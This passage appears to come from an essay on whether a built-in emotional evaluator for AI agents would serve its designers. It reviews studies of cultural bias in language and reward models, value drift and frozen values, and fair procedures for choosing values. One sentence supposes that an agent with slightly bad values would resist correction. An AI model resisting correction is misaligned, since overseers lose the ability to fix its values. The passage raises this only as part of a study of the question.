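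When the questions named no country, the models' answers were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from a country's surveyed position. A model that always gave the global average, the centre of the map, would have been closer, at an average of 0.40 units. Naming the country reduced the distance to between 0.15 and 0.24. The models can therefore approximate other cultures' values when told which country to consider, but their default answers don't represent the world.

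*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) found a similar default in Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google. When asked to answer as a typical human, the model gave answers similar to those from Catholic countries in Europe. Its answers also varied much less than real people's, so an evaluator built on it could miss minority views even if it got the average right. Giving models descriptions of individual survey respondents' values made their predictions more accurate, especially for countries such as Ghana that appear little in the training text.

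A model can also know how people would react without using that knowledge. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 survey questions to four models. The initial gap between GPT-5.4's answers and those of a country's people was about 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1. Telling the model that the user came from that country reduced the gap by only 0.007, while asking the model to predict how a person from there would answer reduced the gap by 0.073. An evaluator might therefore do better if engineers asked it to predict a particular group's reaction instead of giving its own verdict. The engineers would still have to choose the group, and most of the gap remained even when the model was asked to predict.

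Reward models are the closest existing equivalent to a frozen evaluator. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven older, open reward models with American opinion surveys. The models tended to rank social groups in a similar order (average rank correlation 0.67), and their preferences best matched those of less-educated people from the American South. The models' developers probably did not intend this, and most of them probably do not belong to that group.

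A module can also pick up unintended values from the language model it is built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models built on Meta's Llama favour words associated with agency, roughly a person's power to act and achieve, while those built on Gemma favour words associated with communion, or closeness to others. The underlying models show the same leanings. Even if a team chose its human raters carefully, the module's values could still depend on whether the team started from Llama or Gemma.

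These accidents weaken the claim that the module would encode only its designers' preferences, but they are hardly reassuring, because nobody checked the values they introduced. Switching suppliers may not help much. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* found that 21 language models all gave answers aligned with the same 41% of human preferences.

Training on more varied reactions could represent more people, but it would not free designers from moral choices. Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, tested five older models and found that the less Western-leaning ones were 2% to 4% more likely to give answers that violated human rights. For example, some models agreed that a husband should always know where his wife is. The researchers judged the answers against regional charters from Asia, the Arab world and Africa as well as the Universal Declaration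 of Human Rights, so the standard was not purely Western. The models also differed in other ways, so their cultural range may not explain the result. But designers who collect everyone's reactions will collect some from people who want to deny others their rights, and must then either train the module on those reactions or decide which to leave out.

### Freezing the morals of one period

Gallup polls found that 4% of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people in 1958, and 94% did in 2021. Even an evaluator trained on a perfectly representative sample of Americans in 1958 and then frozen would still penalise such marriages today. An evaluator frozen now would probably contain equally serious errors, and we don't know what they are.

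Designers face what Byrnes calls the "value drift dilemma". If they don't lock in any values, even that torture is bad, they can't predict what an AI will want once its technology and understanding have changed. If they do lock values in, they block moral progress and make the AI brittle in a changing world. Byrnes would mostly let values keep changing, as he would with an agent's visceral reactions.

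Values don't always move in one direction either. Of the 40 countries that Daryani and colleagues studied, ten moved fairly steadily across the map over about two decades, while six, including India, Japan and Zimbabwe, turned back towards earlier positions. Four hardly changed, and the other 20 showed no clear pattern. The language models gave a dated picture of these changes:

| Model | Average lag behind the latest survey | Share of steady change captured |
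|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 4.5 years | 56% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 4.7 years | 68% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.0 years | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.0 years | 45% |

The lag is the average time between a country's latest survey and the survey, earlier or current, that best matched the model's portrayal of that country. An evaluator that relied on such a model could already be several years out of date when engineers froze it. Older values can be better than current ones, but the designers should at least know which year's values they are freezing.

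Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment*, propose regular updates, much as democracies hold regular elections. They would also score more than the result of an action:

score = Uₓ(s, a, s′, t)

Here x is the person judging, s the situation before the action, a the action, s′ the situation afterwards and t the time of the judgement. Classical utilitarianism would score only s′. Because the fuller version also includes x and t, two people could judge the same act differently, and one person could judge it differently ten years later.

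People can still update a fixed evaluator regularly by revising it from outside. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025), a review of 172 papers, likewise concludes that alignment is an ongoing process between people and machines.

But whoever controls the updates has power over every robot that receives them. A module that nobody can revise would stop a tyrant from changing the robots' values, but it would also stop a reformer. And if agents try to preserve their values, as Byrnes hopes good ones will, an agent with slightly bad values would resist correction.

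### A fair way to choose

Every AI system reflects somebody's choices, with or without an emotional module. A delivery robot without emotions still needs a rule for how closely it may pass a pedestrian. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, argued in 2020 that developers should look for principles that people with different moral views could accept as fair, rather than try to find the one true moral theory and install it.

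He discusses three ways to do this. Developers could look for values that many traditions already support for their own reasons, such as human rights. They could ask which principles people would choose if they didn't know their position in society. Or they could combine people's actual views, for example by voting. The second approach gives a fairly clear answer in the playground case. Someone who might turn out to be the parent, the manufacturer or the child would probably want a high weight on the child's pain.

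Gabriel's argument is the most convincing reply to the objection, because designers can do what it requires. Gabriel concedes that their choices are not neutral. The procedure is not neutral either, because someone must decide who takes part, what to ask and whether to use the average or the median. A survey that McKinlay and colleagues cite found that Western ethical values dominate the design of artificial moral agents. If the researchers who design these agents also designed the procedure, they might unintentionally favour those values.

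Developers have already tried using the public's judgement in place of their own. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. About half of the ideas in the public's principles overlapped with those in Anthropic's own. A model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias on a standard test than one trained on Anthropic's, and was about as capable. This suggests that public input can change a model's principles without making it much less capable.

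An emotional module would be harder to put to a vote than the written list in this exercise. Participants split over whether an AI should put the common good before individual liberty, and the organisers left the disputed statements out. Designers couldn't leave such a question open in an evaluator that adds up its drives, because any two drives have some relative weight even if nobody chose it. They would have to ask people about trade-offs, as in the example with the three parents, and those questions are harder to answer than whether honesty is good. Some of the people most affected, such as small children, couldn't answer them at all.

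### People don't choose their emotions either

Nobody chooses the genes and upbringing that give them their emotions. We don't usually conclude that a woman's kindness is only her parents' preference, even if they worked hard to instil it. She may have thought about it since and be glad of it, and her neighbours benefit wherever it came from. Similarly, we can learn little about whether a robot's sympathy is good, or whom it helps, from the fact that an engineer put it there. This is a strong reply to the view that a value is suspect merely because somebody instilled it.

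But the comparison with evolution and parents is a weaker reply to worries about power. Evolution had no commercial motive. Parents have limited control, and their children meet teachers, friends and strangers who want other things for them. Parents also raise individual children, while a million robots could share one evaluator. Those robots would share its mistakes, and nobody could learn from one that was brought up differently. Byrnes counts the ability to choose whom an AI admires as an advantage over parents, but that added control makes the comparison less reassuring.

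Designers could try to reduce their influence by building in only a few widely shared drives and letting the agent learn the rest. For example, they might install only the distress signal that Heyes's account of empathy requires. Each family could then raise its robot in its own way, and a robot could learn local customs that its designers didn't know.

This approach gives up some of the safety that the fixed evaluator was meant to provide, because the designers can't foresee everything the agent will learn. They also still influence the agent's experience. If they use an ordinary language model to provide that experience, they bring back the model's leanings. If they leave it to each family, a robot could learn cruelty from a cruel family. A ban on serious harm would limit the damage, but the designers would have to decide what counts as serious harm.

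### Chosen by designers or serving designers

Designers would choose much of what goes into the module, but it wouldn't necessarily serve them. Engineers choose how much smoke sets off a smoke alarm, but the alarm serves the people in the house. A useful test for any drive is whether it could ever work against its designers' interests. A drive against causing pain would keep a robot gentle even if children found gentle play a little dull and the company sold fewer robots as a result. A drive to keep children playing as long as possible would come just as much from the designers, but it would mainly serve the company.

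By this test, the most worrying drives are those that refer to particular people. The wish for approval depends on whose approval counts, and submission, which LeCun wants as a guardrail, depends on who gives the orders. If both refer to the company's management, they serve the designers quite directly, so an outside auditor could reasonably start with these drives. Sympathy is less worrying because it can benefit people the designers have never met, as long as the agent recognises them as people.

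Whether the module would do worse than today's methods on this problem depends on how engineers build it. Written principles are easier to dispute than a trained evaluator, although the biases of the model that interprets them also affect the result. Human feedback has most of the problems of a trained evaluator, because somebody selects the raters and writes their instructions, and the reward model can learn values that nobody intended. An emotional module trained on the same raters' reactions would be equally representative. A permanently frozen module would be worse than either method, because developers can rewrite principles and collect new feedback.

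One possible advantage of a separate module is that, if it had a few named drives, the company could publish their weights and outsiders could test each drive on its own. Parents who learned that the robot's weight on pain was 0.5 could demand a higher one without knowing anything about neural networks. They would still need someone to check that the part labelled "pain" responds to a child who is hurt but not crying. The company would also have to let outsiders check this, and it has less reason to do so if the module serves the company.
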